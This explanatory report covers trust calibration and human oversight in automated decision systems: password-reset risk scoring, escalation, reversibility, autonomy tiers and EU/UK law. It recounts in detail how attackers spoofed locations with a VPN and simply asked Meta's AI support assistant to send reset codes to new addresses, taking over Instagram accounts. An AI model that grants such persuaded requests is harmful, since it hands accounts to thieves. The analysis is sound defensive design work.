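# Trust Calibration in AI Systems That Make Consequential Decisions Without a Human in the Loop

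## What calibrated trust means when no person checks each decision

Trust calibration means matching how much people or software rely on something to how reliable it is. Researchers developed the idea by studying people who work alongside automatic controls, such as pilots and plant operators. It also applies to automated decisions, which take effect without a person judging each case. Software now resets passwords, releases payments, approves loans and removes online posts in this way. Its designers must choose which cases it may decide by itself and which it should pass to a person.

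When someone abroad clicks "forgot password" on a phone the service has never seen, that person may be the account's owner, travelling with a new phone, or a thief. The *Glossary* in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's (NIST) digital identity guidelines defines account recovery as regaining ownership of an account along with its information and privileges, so approving a thief's request gives the thief everything in the account.

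The system can grant the request, refuse it, ask for more proof (a further check), or hand the case to a person (escalation). *Is It Really You Who Forgot the Password?* (Büttner, Pedersen and colleagues, 2024) describes how a service can choose among the first three. The service compares details such as the network address and browser with the account's history and computes a risk score, which ranks cases by how suspicious they are. If the risk is low, the ordinary recovery process continues. If it is medium, the service adds challenges, such as questions about the account. If it is high, the service may block the attempt, though the researchers warn that this can lock out the real owner. Their scheme has no human reviewer, and adding one would help only if the system could identify the cases that need review.

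### Reliance by people and reliance by the system

The older sense of trust calibration concerns people. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the behaviour that may follow. An operator can trust a machine without relying on it, for instance when there is no time to switch it on.

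Trust that exceeds a machine's capabilities is called overtrust, and it leads to misuse. For example, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Trust that falls short of the machine's capabilities is called distrust, or undertrust, and it leads to disuse. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

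Lee and See add two finer properties. Resolution is how precisely trust tracks differences in capability. A fraud analyst who trusts a tool that is right 70% of the time about as much as one that is right 99% of the time has poor resolution. Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular function or moment. The same analyst might have good reason to rely on a tool for domestic logins but little for foreign ones, or for any login in the week after a software update.

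Most of the experimental evidence concerns people who are present while the machine works. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) reviewed 96 publications that tried to match users' trust to a system's abilities. Many tested decision aids, whose advice the user could follow or reject. Studies in which the machine took over the task mostly involved self-driving vehicles. All the experiments took place online or in laboratories. This evidence only weakly supports conclusions about a bank or a social network that decides thousands of cases overnight.

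The other sense of trust calibration concerns how much the system relies on its own evidence and conclusions. "Trust" here is shorthand for designers' choices, such as how much a familiar device counts in the requester's favour, or how high an estimate must be before the system acts. Calibration in this sense requires calibrated probabilities, meaning that 90% of the requests the system rates 90% likely to be genuine should be genuine. It also requires each input to carry weight in proportion to its accuracy.

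AI agents may depend on unreliable information from other systems. *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools* (2026) considers agents that investigate network attacks. These agents rarely look at raw traffic and instead use labels and confidence figures from other detectors, which can disagree, degrade or fall under an attacker's control. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) measured misplaced reliance in agents that delegate work to other agents. When the delegating agent could choose which of its four subagents to consult, it received no evidence contradicting any of their answers in 73.2% of tasks. When it consulted all four, the figure was still 48.8%. It never reassigned work without contradicting evidence. A lack of objections may therefore mean only that the system consulted too few sources.

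This second sense matters most when no person reviews each case. If a clerk approves every password reset, the clerk can catch an inflated estimate before it does harm. Without the clerk, the estimate alone determines the outcome of that request and of every similar one that follows.

When the system escalates a case, a human reviewer must again decide how far to rely on it. A reviewer who sees the system's score may lean on it too heavily (automation bias) or disregard it when it is right. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe the most demanding form of oversight as synergy, in which people correct the machine's errors and leave its sound outputs alone. Synergy is unusually hard to achieve on escalated cases, which reach the reviewer because the system's estimate was weak. A reviewer who has learned that the system is right 99% of the time overall will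 overtrust it on these cases, because their trust lacks what Lee and See call specificity.

### Where the person stands

A consequential decision, in the ordinary sense, materially affects somebody's money, access, opportunities or safety. Statutes can define the term more narrowly. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, whose main duties begin on January 1, 2027, covers decisions in fields such as employment, lending, housing and health care. It excludes content moderation and fraud-prevention technologies, including identity verification. A password reset probably falls outside that definition, yet losing an email account can cut its owner off from a bank, an employer and years of correspondence.

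The common terms for human involvement have long been used in debates about autonomous weapons. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) describes a human "in the loop" as taking a direct part in the process, a human "on the loop" as overseeing a process that otherwise runs automatically, and a human "off" or "out of" the loop as absent from the process.

In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) use a causal test, rather than the vague measure of distance from the loop, to separate a person in the loop from a person on it. A person is in the loop if no decision can be made without their contribution, and on the loop if the process runs by default but they can stop or change it. In practice, the test is what happens if the person does nothing. If a reset needs a sign-off, the request waits, but if a supervisor has ten minutes to veto it, the reset goes through. An older scale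 of automation treats approval and veto as neighbouring steps, but Baum and Laux argue that they give the person different kinds of role.

One service can contain all of these arrangements. A reviewer is in the loop for an escalated reset, but everyone is out of the loop when the system grants a reset in a second. Account holders can also act as supervisors. Büttner and colleagues tested Google's recovery process between October 2021 and March 2022, using accounts with a phone number set up as a second login factor. Someone who used a familiar browser but could not open the account's email could verify the phone and then wait 48 hours for a reset link. During the wait, Google notified the account owner, who could stop the process if they read the notice in time.

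People can still have a role in overseeing a system when they don't check each decision. Baum and Laux also count as "on the loop" someone who reviews logs afterwards and adjusts the system's future behaviour, and someone who sets limits before it runs and revises them in light of the results. Neither can step in to correct the handling of an individual request. A live supervisor may not realistically be able to intervene either, and would then be on the loop in name only. Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"* points out that people grow bored and distracted when they watch largely autonomous machines, and that many such machines act too fast for anyone to challenge them.

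### Two errors, and two ways for escalation to fail

A false accept grants a request that the system should have refused, and a false refusal rejects one it should have granted. In a password reset, a false accept gives a thief the account, while a false refusal locks out its owner. NIST's *Digital Identity Risk Management* treats both errors as risks that an organisation must assess: the harm from letting impostors in, and the additional harm that the identity system itself introduces.

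The Google tests show how easily a precaution against admitting a thief can lock out the owner. From an unfamiliar browser, the option to recover an account using the phone and a 48-hour wait was no longer available. Recovery required both the registered phone and access to the account's email. The researchers owned the test accounts, so refusing them for lack of email access was an error, although the same rule would have stopped a thief who had stolen only the phone.

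Escalation can reduce both errors if it happens at the right rate and for the right cases, but by default it may not happen at all. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) explains that a standard model returns a prediction for every input, including inputs on which it is likely to be wrong, unless its designers give it a way to abstain. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator for EU institutions, adds in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that even a system that detects high uncertainty may carry on if it has no explicit mechanism for handing over to an operator. In its example, a benefits system that finds income records that conflict with an applicant's declared income should alert an operator and, where necessary, transfer control.

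The opposite failure is to escalate too much. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) describes a trade-off in which a stricter confidence requirement should lower the error rate among the cases a model decides but increase the number it declines to decide.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a service receives 100,000 reset requests a day. If it decides all of them and wrongly grants one in 500, it gives 200 accounts a day to the wrong people, and an attacker who learns what works can repeat it. If it escalates one request in twenty, reviewers receive 5,000 cases a day. At ten minutes each, those cases take more than 800 hours, or about 100 full shifts. A team of twenty would have to cut each review to two minutes or make account owners wait for days, and hurried reviewers may approve whatever the system suggests.

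The escalation rate alone does not show whether a system escalates too many cases or too few. A system with poor estimates can do both at once, sending reviewers thousands of easy cases while it wrongly settles the hard ones itself.

### Ambiguous, missing and forged evidence

A system can be uncertain about a request for different reasons, and a single probability doesn't distinguish them. *Uncertainty-Aware Reliable Text Classification* (2021) gives an example. Evidence of 50 for each of two answers gives a probability of 50%, and so does evidence of 1 for each. The first case represents conflict, because the system has plenty of information pointing both ways, and the second represents ignorance, because it has almost none.

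Ambiguous evidence is the first of these situations. The traveller's phone is new and the country is unusual, but the time of day and the typing pattern fit the owner. Hendrickx and colleagues note that further training examples may not help here, because the model's features may not separate the two possibilities. More of the same signals will not help much either. The useful response is to seek a different kind of evidence, such as proof that the requester holds a registered security key, or to refer the case to a person who can weigh circumstances the model does not represent.

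When evidence is missing, a system should try to fix the gap before making a judgement. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a method for specifying what business AI agents may do, gives each required item of evidence one of four statuses: resolved with a value, empty match, lookup error, or stale. An empty match means that the search worked but found nothing, while a lookup error means that the search failed. In the reset example, an empty match in the device history shows that the service has no record of this phone, which is equally true of an owner's new phone and a thief's. A lookup error, such as a timeout, shows nothing about the requester. Careless code reports both as "no suspicious history found". *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), on AI agents that sort security alerts, similarly separates evidence of harmless activity from a search that found nothing.

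*Agentic Behavior Engineering* also distinguishes three responses that designers often merge. The system can abstain, withholding a conclusion and explaining why, escalate to an accountable person, or ask the requester to clarify what they want. Merging these responses hides whether the problem was the evidence, the risk or the request.

Forged evidence is more dangerous because it need not look uncertain. A thief who copies the owner's browser details and routes the connection through the owner's home city gives the system complete and consistent evidence, which raises its estimate that the thief is the owner. Hendrickx and colleagues list deliberately misleading inputs among the reasons a case may differ from the training data, but a good forgery can resemble that data closely, so the system has to check where the evidence came from. For identity evidence, NIST requires both validation,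 which confirms that a document is authentic and accurate, and verification, which confirms that it belongs to the applicant and should therefore catch a stolen passport that passes validation.

Automated checks can easily accept defective evidence if it is well formed. *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (2026) tested two AI verifiers on 24 altered versions of six sound dossiers about computer networks. Each version had one of four kinds of visible defect, such as an outdated snapshot or a summary presented as raw device output. The verifiers, which ran on the small models GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark, accepted all 24. So did the system's existing rules, which did not cover those defects. A separate rule-based checker rejected every altered dossier and accepted every sound one, as expected, because the researchers had written it for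 exactly those four kinds of defect. Stronger models might do better, but the result still supports using fixed checks, conditions in ordinary code that no score or model judgement can override, for forgeries that designers can foresee. It does not show that such checks would catch other forgeries.

### From signals to review

For the traveller's reset, the service first applies fixed checks, such as a limit on the number of attempts. It then gathers context signals (device, network, location, time and past behaviour) and records which lookups failed. A model combines the signals into a risk score, and a separate step converts the score into a calibrated probability that the requester is the owner. The service compares this probability with set thresholds to decide whether to grant the reset, refuse it or ask for more proof. If the answer is still unclear, the case goes to a reviewer, who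 needs the underlying evidence as well as the score. Later the service compares its decisions with what it has learned since, including complaints from owners. It also needs to investigate a sample of the resets it granted automatically, because otherwise a false accept that nobody reports will count as a success and make the next estimate too high.

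## Deciding what the system may settle alone

A service that resets passwords usually handles dozens of other requests, and evidence good enough for one may be far too weak for another. Its designers therefore begin by listing the actions the system can take and sorting them by how much harm a wrong approval would do, how soon, and whether anyone could reverse it. Then they decide which conditions the system may judge from evidence and which ones ordinary code must always enforce. The law may bar the system from making some decisions, however the designers have sorted them.

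### Harm, reversibility and speed

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which deals with AI models that build, defend and test software, uses five properties of an action to set how far a designer may automate it: how severe a mistake would be, whether and how quickly someone can undo it, whether anything independent of the model can verify the result, whether an adversary can shape the inputs, and time-criticality. The paper treats reversibility as the most important because an error that can be undone is only a setback. Time-criticality compares the time available for a decision with the time a competent person needs to review it. If the decision can't wait for a reviewer, the designer must either let the system act without approval of each case or not automate the action at all.

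It also matters how soon a decision must take effect and how quickly a mistake can do harm. A shop cannot hold a card payment for an hour for review, but a person locked out of an account can usually wait that long. A thief who gets in may need only minutes to copy messages or change the contact details, so a delay that the owner is told about hurts the thief much more than the owner. This makes account recovery a good candidate for waiting periods.

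Reversibility is harder to judge than it looks. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, count an action as exactly reversible only if the earlier state is fully recorded, the party responsible can restore it without help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change. Suppose a thief changes the email address on an account. The service can probably restore the old address from its records, so the first two conditions hold. The third fails once the thief uses the new address to get in and read the owner's messages.

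One scheme sorts AI agents' actions into five classes. R0 covers reading, R1 requires exact restoration, and R2 permits a limited difference that the responsible party accepts. R3 is the default for destructive operations inside a closed system. R4 includes any action that deliberately sends content to outsiders and any action the classifier does not recognise. The class depends on the details of a call as well as its name. By the same logic, sending a reset link to the address on file and sending one to an address someone just typed are different actions, even if the same function performs both.

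Careful people can still classify the same action differently. Sufi classified 148 of the software tools in the project's registry, working mostly from ratings that an AI system proposed. Only 75 of the ratings matched the registry's draft, and 67 were higher. The differences came partly from assumptions about whether outsiders would see a change and who could reverse it, so designers should record those assumptions beside each class.

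A service also cannot send a person everything that is hard to reverse. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded runs of AI agents against a gate of this kind, and it would have required approval 1,904 times in 1,209 harmless runs. The figure would vary with the mix of tasks, but that many requests could lead to approval fatigue, which *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes as users clicking "approve" by reflex.

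### Fixed checks before judgement

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* describes checking rules in a fixed order. Rules that forbid an action come first and override everything else. Rules that allow low-risk actions come next, and any action that neither set covers goes to a person. An automated decision system can instead have the model judge those remaining actions and send a person only the ones the model cannot settle.

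A condition belongs in a fixed check when the service can look up a definite answer, such as whether an email address is on file or how many attempts somebody has made today. A model can help with questions the service can't look up, such as whether a new phone in a foreign city belongs to a travelling owner. A language model could also compare two email addresses and get it right nearly every time, but an attacker can keep trying and can argue with it, which wouldn't work on an equality test in ordinary code. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, told Krebs on Security (2026) that AI support bots are as vulnerable to persuasion and trickery as human support staff.

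Rules that allow an action should state what must be true for it to be safe. Waghmare and Sufi warn against giving an action a lower class merely because it shows no obvious sign of danger. For a reset, "the owner confirmed this address more than 30 days ago" would be a sound rule, but "nothing about this address looks suspicious" would not.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes five tiers of autonomy, T0 to T4. At T3 an agent handles a whole task and asks a person for help when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard. At T4 it acts without real-time approval, but software blocks any action outside its limits. The paper's example of T4 is card-fraud screening, which approves or declines a payment within milliseconds under preset rules. An account service would probably mix the two tiers. Under the proposal, a firm's claim that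 an agent is reliable fails if a control is documented but missing from the running system.

### The Instagram thefts of 2026

Meta, which owns Instagram, had spent some months automating its account support. *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (Meta, 2025) announced better recognition of users' usual devices and locations, simpler verification during recovery, and a test of an AI support assistant on Facebook. In March, Meta (2026) announced a wide rollout of the assistant, which could reset passwords on Facebook and would later do so on Instagram. Meta had also begun offering it, in selected cases, to people who could not log in to either service.

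The attack took little skill. Krebs on Security described a video, which pro-Iranian hackers released on Telegram, of an attacker using a VPN to appear to be in or near the account owner's home town. The attacker requested a password reset, opened a chat with the assistant and told it to link the account to a new email address. The assistant sent that address a one-time code that allowed a reset. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* quotes the message from one such video, which gave a username and an email address and ended with a thank-you. Attackers defaced the Obama White House account and that of the US Space Force's Chief Master Sergeant. The hackers also boasted of seizing short usernames with a resale value of more than half a million dollars.

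Meta gave its own explanation in *Incident Notification* (2026), a June 5 letter to Nebraska's attorney general. The company wrote that the recovery tool "worked properly and functioned as intended". But because of a bug in a separate code path, the system did not check that the address the requester gave matched the one on the account. It sent a reset link to the new address instead of rejecting the request.

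The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) list 20,225 people affected and a notification date of June 19. The number affected is probably an upper bound on the number of thefts. For Nebraska, Meta counted users whose password was reset through the tool, who had no two-factor authentication and whose account an intruder had probably entered. It called the resulting 37 an upper bound because some of those logins may have been by the account's owner.

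The dates are less certain. Meta's message to users, *Notice of security incident* (2026), puts the exposure between April 17 and May 31, the day Meta discovered the fault. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) repeats a report that Telegram users had discussed the weakness since March. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (Whittaker, 2026) mentions reports that thefts continued in early June, after Meta's fix. Neither article shows how many accounts were affected outside Meta's dates.

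Two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof, such as a code from a phone, as well as the password, probably kept the attackers out of accounts that used it. According to Meta's letter, an attacker who had reset a password could log in only if the owner had not turned two-factor authentication on. The hackers themselves said that their method failed on protected accounts, according to Krebs on Security. Hackers have little reason to understate their success, so their agreement with Meta is fairly strong evidence. Some early reports differed. MacRumors (2026) reported that two-factor authentication seemed to have failed in some cases, and Tangermann (2026), in *Meta’s AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access*, wrote that changing the email address let the attackers complete it. Engadget corrected its article on June 10 to say that attackers had targeted protected accounts with resets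 but had not got in.

### What the missing check explains

If Meta's account is right, the missing comparison is enough to explain the thefts. Distinguishing the tool from the code path may help engineers find the fault, but it matters little for trust calibration. Hsu and colleagues assess the whole deployment, including its tools, credentials and configuration, and by that standard the recovery system failed. The system could also do more than its job required. If the function that sends reset links accepts only a username and looks up the address itself, nobody can supply a different address, either in a form or by persuading a chatbot.

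It is unclear whether the assistant could change the address stored on the account. The video showed it agreeing to add a new address, while Meta's letter describes only a link sent to an address that the system failed to verify. If the assistant could change the stored address, a later comparison against it would have found a match, so the service would have needed to run its check when the address was changed.

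The system might have caught some of the thefts if it had weighed context better. MacRumors and Engadget inferred that it relied on location, though Meta's letter doesn't mention location. If they are right, the system gave heavy weight to something an attacker can fake with a VPN. A request to send a reset link to an address the account has never used deserves suspicion even if it seems to come from the owner's area. In March, Meta had described a separate system that stopped a takeover by detecting a new location, a password change and profile edits together. A VPN set to the owner's area would hide the new location.

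The pattern across accounts was easier to see than anything in a single request. The 20,225 accounts work out to about 450 a day over the 45 days in Meta's notice, though takeovers increased once the method became public. The system should never have sent a reset link to an address not on file, so a running count of such links could have exposed the fault within days, long before videos circulated on Telegram.

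Escalation to a human would have helped only if an unknown address had triggered it. A reviewer who saw a matching location and a polite message, but not the address on file, might have approved the request too. Even a refusal would not have helped if the faulty code had already sent the link. 404 Media reported that people who had lost their accounts could not reach a human. Better access to staff might have helped them recover their accounts sooner and alerted Meta earlier, but the first victims would still have lost their accounts.

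Some thieves would get past all of these measures. A thief who controls the owner's email inbox will pass the address comparison, and if they also have the owner's laptop, the context will look right and a reviewer will see nothing wrong. The comparison also turns away owners who have lost access to their old email. They need a slower route with further checks, and thieves will try that route too. A fixed check is also code and can be broken, as this one was. Accounts with two-factor authentication survived because they had a second check that did not depend on the first.

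### Limiting the damage of a wrong grant

Since some wrong grants will get through, designers also have to limit what each one can cost.

A holding period, such as Google's 48-hour wait, delays a decision's effect so that the service can fully reverse a mistaken approval before anything happens. The service must notify the owner through the contact details that were on the account before the request, since a thief will receive anything sent to a newly added address. The notice should state plainly what is about to happen and offer a way to cancel. Jane Wong, a former Meta researcher quoted by Tangermann, found that her password had been changed and couldn't tell whether the cause was a glitch or a hacking attempt.

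Waiting for an owner to object protects only owners who read their notices. The Obama White House account had not posted since 2017, and quite possibly nobody was checking its inbox. For dormant accounts, a service could require the owner's approval instead of treating silence as consent.

Caps limit the total loss when the other defences fail. Suppose a service allows at most 50 resets a day (an invented figure) through addresses new to the account. Over 45 days, a fault like Instagram's could then expose at most 2,250 accounts. The code that enforces the cap should count reset links as they are sent, separately from the check it backs up. When resets reach the cap, the service should pause them and alert an engineer, much as Hsu and colleagues expect a T4 system to fall back to a tested safe state and notify a person afterwards. An attacker could use up the day's allowance to block genuine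 owners, so the service also needs limits per device or network and a manual route that stays open.

Reversing an account theft returns control to the owner, but it cannot make messages private again once the thief has read them. Meta disabled the assistant, cancelled outstanding reset links, put affected accounts behind a mandatory security checkpoint and told their owners to reset their passwords. It also warned users that the intruder might have reached connected Facebook or Threads accounts.

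Restoring an account from an earlier copy can erase legitimate changes made since. In file experiments by Waghmare and Sufi, restoring a saved copy wiped out legitimate changes made after the agent's edit. A procedure that merged the versions kept the later work when the edits were in separate paragraphs, and made no changes when they overlapped. An account service should likewise restore the email address, password and login sessions one by one, and keep anything the owner has posted since.

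### Restricting what a doubtful login can do

A service can also let somebody in with fewer rights than usual. *Adaptive Authorization as a Second Line of Defense* (Alnour, Nuseibeh and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that stronger login checks would not have stopped. In 2023, intruders in the support system of Okta, a login provider, extracted session tokens from files customers had uploaded and used them to hijack active sessions. The damage they could do then depended mostly on what those sessions had permission to do.

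Their method calculates the risk that remains after login:

residual risk = L × I

L is the likelihood of an attack given the chosen login method, and I is the attack's impact if it succeeds. Each asset, such as a set of lab results, has a weight, a sensitivity and an exposure, and I is the sum of their products across all assets. Exposure is 0.25 if the session can only read the asset, 0.5 if it can add entries, 0.75 if it can change them and 1 if it can delete them. In the hospital scenarios, the overall figure is the highest residual risk of any attack. Removing permissions lowers I but does not change L.

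Each restriction adds to a configuration's penalty. Every operation is must-have, nice-to-have or optional, with weights of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. Disabling an operation adds its full weight, while tightening access to its data adds at most three quarters of that. The penalty is the total divided by the combined weight of all operations, so it falls between 0 and 1. A solver, a program that searches for settings that satisfy a list of constraints, finds the configuration with the lowest penalty at each successively lower level of risk and never disables a must-have operation. Administrators choose from these configurations and can approve one in advance for each recurring situation, which helps because the prototype took 22 to 69 seconds to produce a full set for the hospital scenarios.

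In one scenario, a physician logs in from a café at an unusual hour with a smartcard and fingerprint. Without restrictions, the residual risk is 0.2063. Tightening access rights alone lowers it to 0.1564, with a penalty of 0.0881. The lowest risk, 0.0249, carries a penalty of 0.8558 and leaves two of the seven operations running. In all six scenarios, three in hospitals and three in industry, the new method gave a better trade-off than a least-privilege policy, which grants only the minimum permissions for a role. It beat context-based rules in five. The exception was a physician working late on a personal laptop, where the context-based rules reached a risk of 0.029 and the new method got no lower than 0.040, though at a smaller penalty.

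These figures only rank configurations within a scenario. They rest on expert judgement and published literature, so they are not probabilities of a break-in. No independent specialists have assessed the recommended settings, and nobody has tested them against simulated attacks. The scenarios also start from sessions with every right, including deletion, over every asset, so a hospital that already withholds some of those rights would gain less. An operation can also count as "enabled" when it is only partly available. In the strictest café configuration, the physician can read the diagnosis but not change it, although updating it is part of the scenario's goal.

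A social network would need a different exposure scale, because reading private messages may be the main harm there, and reading has the lowest score in these case studies. Alnour and colleagues allow for that adjustment. After a doubtful reset, the service might let the requester browse for a few days but withhold older messages, public posting, connected accounts and username changes. Those limits would have made the Instagram thefts much less valuable. A genuine owner would face the same restrictions, because the service cannot tell an owner from a thief.

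### Five account actions, sorted

Suppose an invented phone company offers five actions through an automated assistant. The limits below are illustrative.

| Action | Harm if an impostor succeeds | Chance of reversal | Fixed checks | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| View a bill | The impostor learns an address and spending | None, but the harm is usually small | Show only the logged-in customer's bill; mask bank details | The system |
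| Move the payment date | Nuisance, perhaps a late fee | Full | Permitted dates only; one change a month | The system, with a notice |
| Send a password reset link | Access to the account, if the thief controls the inbox | Partial | Take the address from the record, never from the request; limit attempts | The system if its estimate is high enough; otherwise a further check |
| Refund credit to a new bank account | Loss of money | The company can repay the customer but may not recover the funds | Cap on the amount; 72-hour hold; notice to existing contacts | The system below the cap, a person above it |
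| Change the recovery email | Lasting control of the account | Poor once the thief has used it | Notice to the old address; seven-day hold without confirmation from an existing contact or security key | The system with that confirmation; otherwise a person |

Showing a bill to an impostor discloses information that the company cannot take back. A scheme that classifies actions by whether they change stored data would still put viewing a bill in the safest class. Automating bill viewing is justified by the small harm of a wrong disclosure, but the harm is not small for a customer hiding from a violent former partner. The company should let such customers hide their address or require a stronger login.

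The recovery email needs the strictest treatment because it determines who will pass the next check. A thief who has changed it can then pass the check for a password reset, so two actions that each looked acceptable together let the thief take over the account. The company therefore has to consider actions in sequence.

Waghmare and Sufi tested a guard that does this for AI agents. Once an agent has read data, any action that could send data out moves to the highest class unless every destination is on an approved list. In the replay, the guard stopped all 29 attack actions that the researchers could identify, while a rule based only on whether an action read or wrote data stopped 18. The guard caught the other 11 only because it treated visiting a web page as a possible leak, so the result may not carry over to other systems. The phone company's equivalent would be a fixed check that blocks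 reset links and refund notices to a recovery address less than seven days old, unless the customer confirmed the change through an existing contact or security key.

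## What the law requires of decisions made without a person

After sorting actions by harm, a designer must also determine which ones the law allows a system to take without a person. Most of the rules come from privacy law and vary by jurisdiction. The European Union prohibits decisions that seriously affect people from being made without human involvement, with some exceptions. The United Kingdom has allowed most such decisions since February 2026, provided the organisation offers certain safeguards. California and Colorado have new rules, but their main requirements have not yet taken effect.

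One hypothetical lender lets its system approve strong loan applications and refuse weak ones, and sends only the ambiguous ones to a clerk. A second lender sends every application to a clerk, but the clerks accept the system's recommendation within seconds. By Baum and Laux's causal test, the second lender's clerks are in the loop because no loan goes out until one of them clicks, but the law requires more than this causal role.

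### The European prohibition and its exceptions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies only if three conditions hold: there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal effects on a person or affects them "similarly significantly". The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The first lender's automatic refusals therefore fall under Article 22, even though a clerk handles other applications, because the article applies to each person's decision separately.

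The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), ruled that Article 22 is a prohibition that applies whether or not applicants invoke it, even though the article describes a right. The ruling, *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), is usually called SCHUFA after the credit agency in the case.

An organisation may still decide automatically if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person gives explicit consent. When it relies on contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The court held that a law authorising automated decisions must guarantee the same rights. Such a law must also require sound statistical methods and measures against discrimination.

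The first lender would probably rely on the contract exception, though lawyers can disagree about what "necessary" means there. The lender could argue that it cannot answer thousands of online applicants promptly without automation. A regulator could reply that the lender already pays clerks to judge the hardest applications, so it could have them check the refusals too. Relying on consent would also be difficult, because people must be free to withhold it and the lender would have to offer a human decision to anyone who did.

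In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a text that would favour the lender. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026), it would let a company decide by automated means alone even when a human could have made the decision. The text was still a proposal in August 2026, and Rijo's *Explaining automated decision-making* (2026) described the existing Article 22 as current law in October.

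### When a score counts as the decision

The SCHUFA case began when a lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German agency that estimates how likely people are to repay. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her. It gave her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the inputs and their weights secret. It also argued that its customers, who received the scores, made the actual decisions.

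The CJEU held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a consumer's loan application in almost all cases when the score was low. The CJEU also saw a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. The agency would then owe the applicant no explanation of the score, and the bank generally could not give one because it would not have the information.

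MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* interprets the judgment as covering more than fully automated processes. Verfassungsblog (2023) finds it less clear that a score is a decision, and notes that the court relied on the German court's description of how banks use scores.

The difference would matter to the second lender if its clerks read each file properly but still followed the recommendation almost every time. On a broad reading, the recommendation would be the decision, because it determines the outcome. The lender could answer that the court was closing a gap between two companies, and that there is no gap when the same company calculates the score and makes the decision. The judgment gives some support to each side, because its test concerns how strongly the score determines the result, but its reasoning about the gap refers to situations with three parties.

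Similarly, if an account service buys risk scores from a vendor and locks out nearly everyone the vendor rates as high risk, the vendor may be making the decisions, provided a lockout is serious enough for Article 22 to apply.

### What makes a review meaningful

EU regulators' 2017 guidelines, which Rijo quotes, say that human involvement cannot be "a token review". Levitina (2024) explains in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider several sources of information. According to PPC Land, the Dutch data protection authority added in a 2025 draft that reviewers must actually overrule the system when a case warrants it.

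The guidelines set no minimum review time. A clerk who looks at an applicant's income and debts could properly decide an easy application quickly. The second lender's clerks fail because they look only at the recommendation. A low rate of disagreement doesn't prove that clerks aren't properly reviewing applications, since they will have little to correct if the system is accurate. Records of what the clerk opened and why they agreed would be better evidence.

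The EDPS recommends that organisations whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations presume the process is automated. Its paper does not offer a legal interpretation, but the presumption is prudent. A lender that wrongly believes Article 22 does not apply because its clerks are involved will probably not tell applicants about the automation or give them a way to contest it. Levitina points out that applicants who don't know about the automation have little chance of detecting a breach. Even a review that satisfies the guidelines may miss errors. Ben Green surveyed oversight policies and found that people often cannot do what the policies require of them.

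### Permission with safeguards in the United Kingdom

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a shift from a general prohibition to a more permissive framework, which took effect on February 5, 2026.

Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging this must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's characteristics or behaviour. If a solely automated decision is significant, the organisation must tell the person about it and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health information. Ministers can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement, so the test may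 change.

The UK's privacy regulator, the ICO, published draft guidance in March 2026. According to the law firm Stevens & Bolton, it requires a reviewer who understands the system and has the authority to override it. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026), a chapter of the draft, says organisations should identify the real decision before they ask whether a person took part in it. In one example, an algorithm sorts arriving hospital patients by urgency. Using that ranking to triage them is automated decision-making if nobody is meaningfully involved, even though staff will presumably treat the patients later. Similarly, the first lender's system makes the decision when it classes an application as a clear refusal, and no clerk takes part in that step. The guidance also covers simple rules, so a fixed check can make an automated decision, as a model can.

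In its discussion of recruitment, the ICO says employers can either involve a person meaningfully and stay outside these provisions, or automate the decision and apply the safeguards. The second lender pays for clerks but has done neither. It may not be unusual, since a draft ICO impact assessment (2026) refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful involvement inconsistently. The guidance was still not final in November, when the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) called its work on AI and automated decisions "forthcoming".

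### Oversight under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts duties on companies that develop "high-risk" systems, including most systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness. Article 14 requires developers to build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stop it, and interpret, disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. The Act separately requires overseers to have the necessary competence, training and authority, as Levitina notes.

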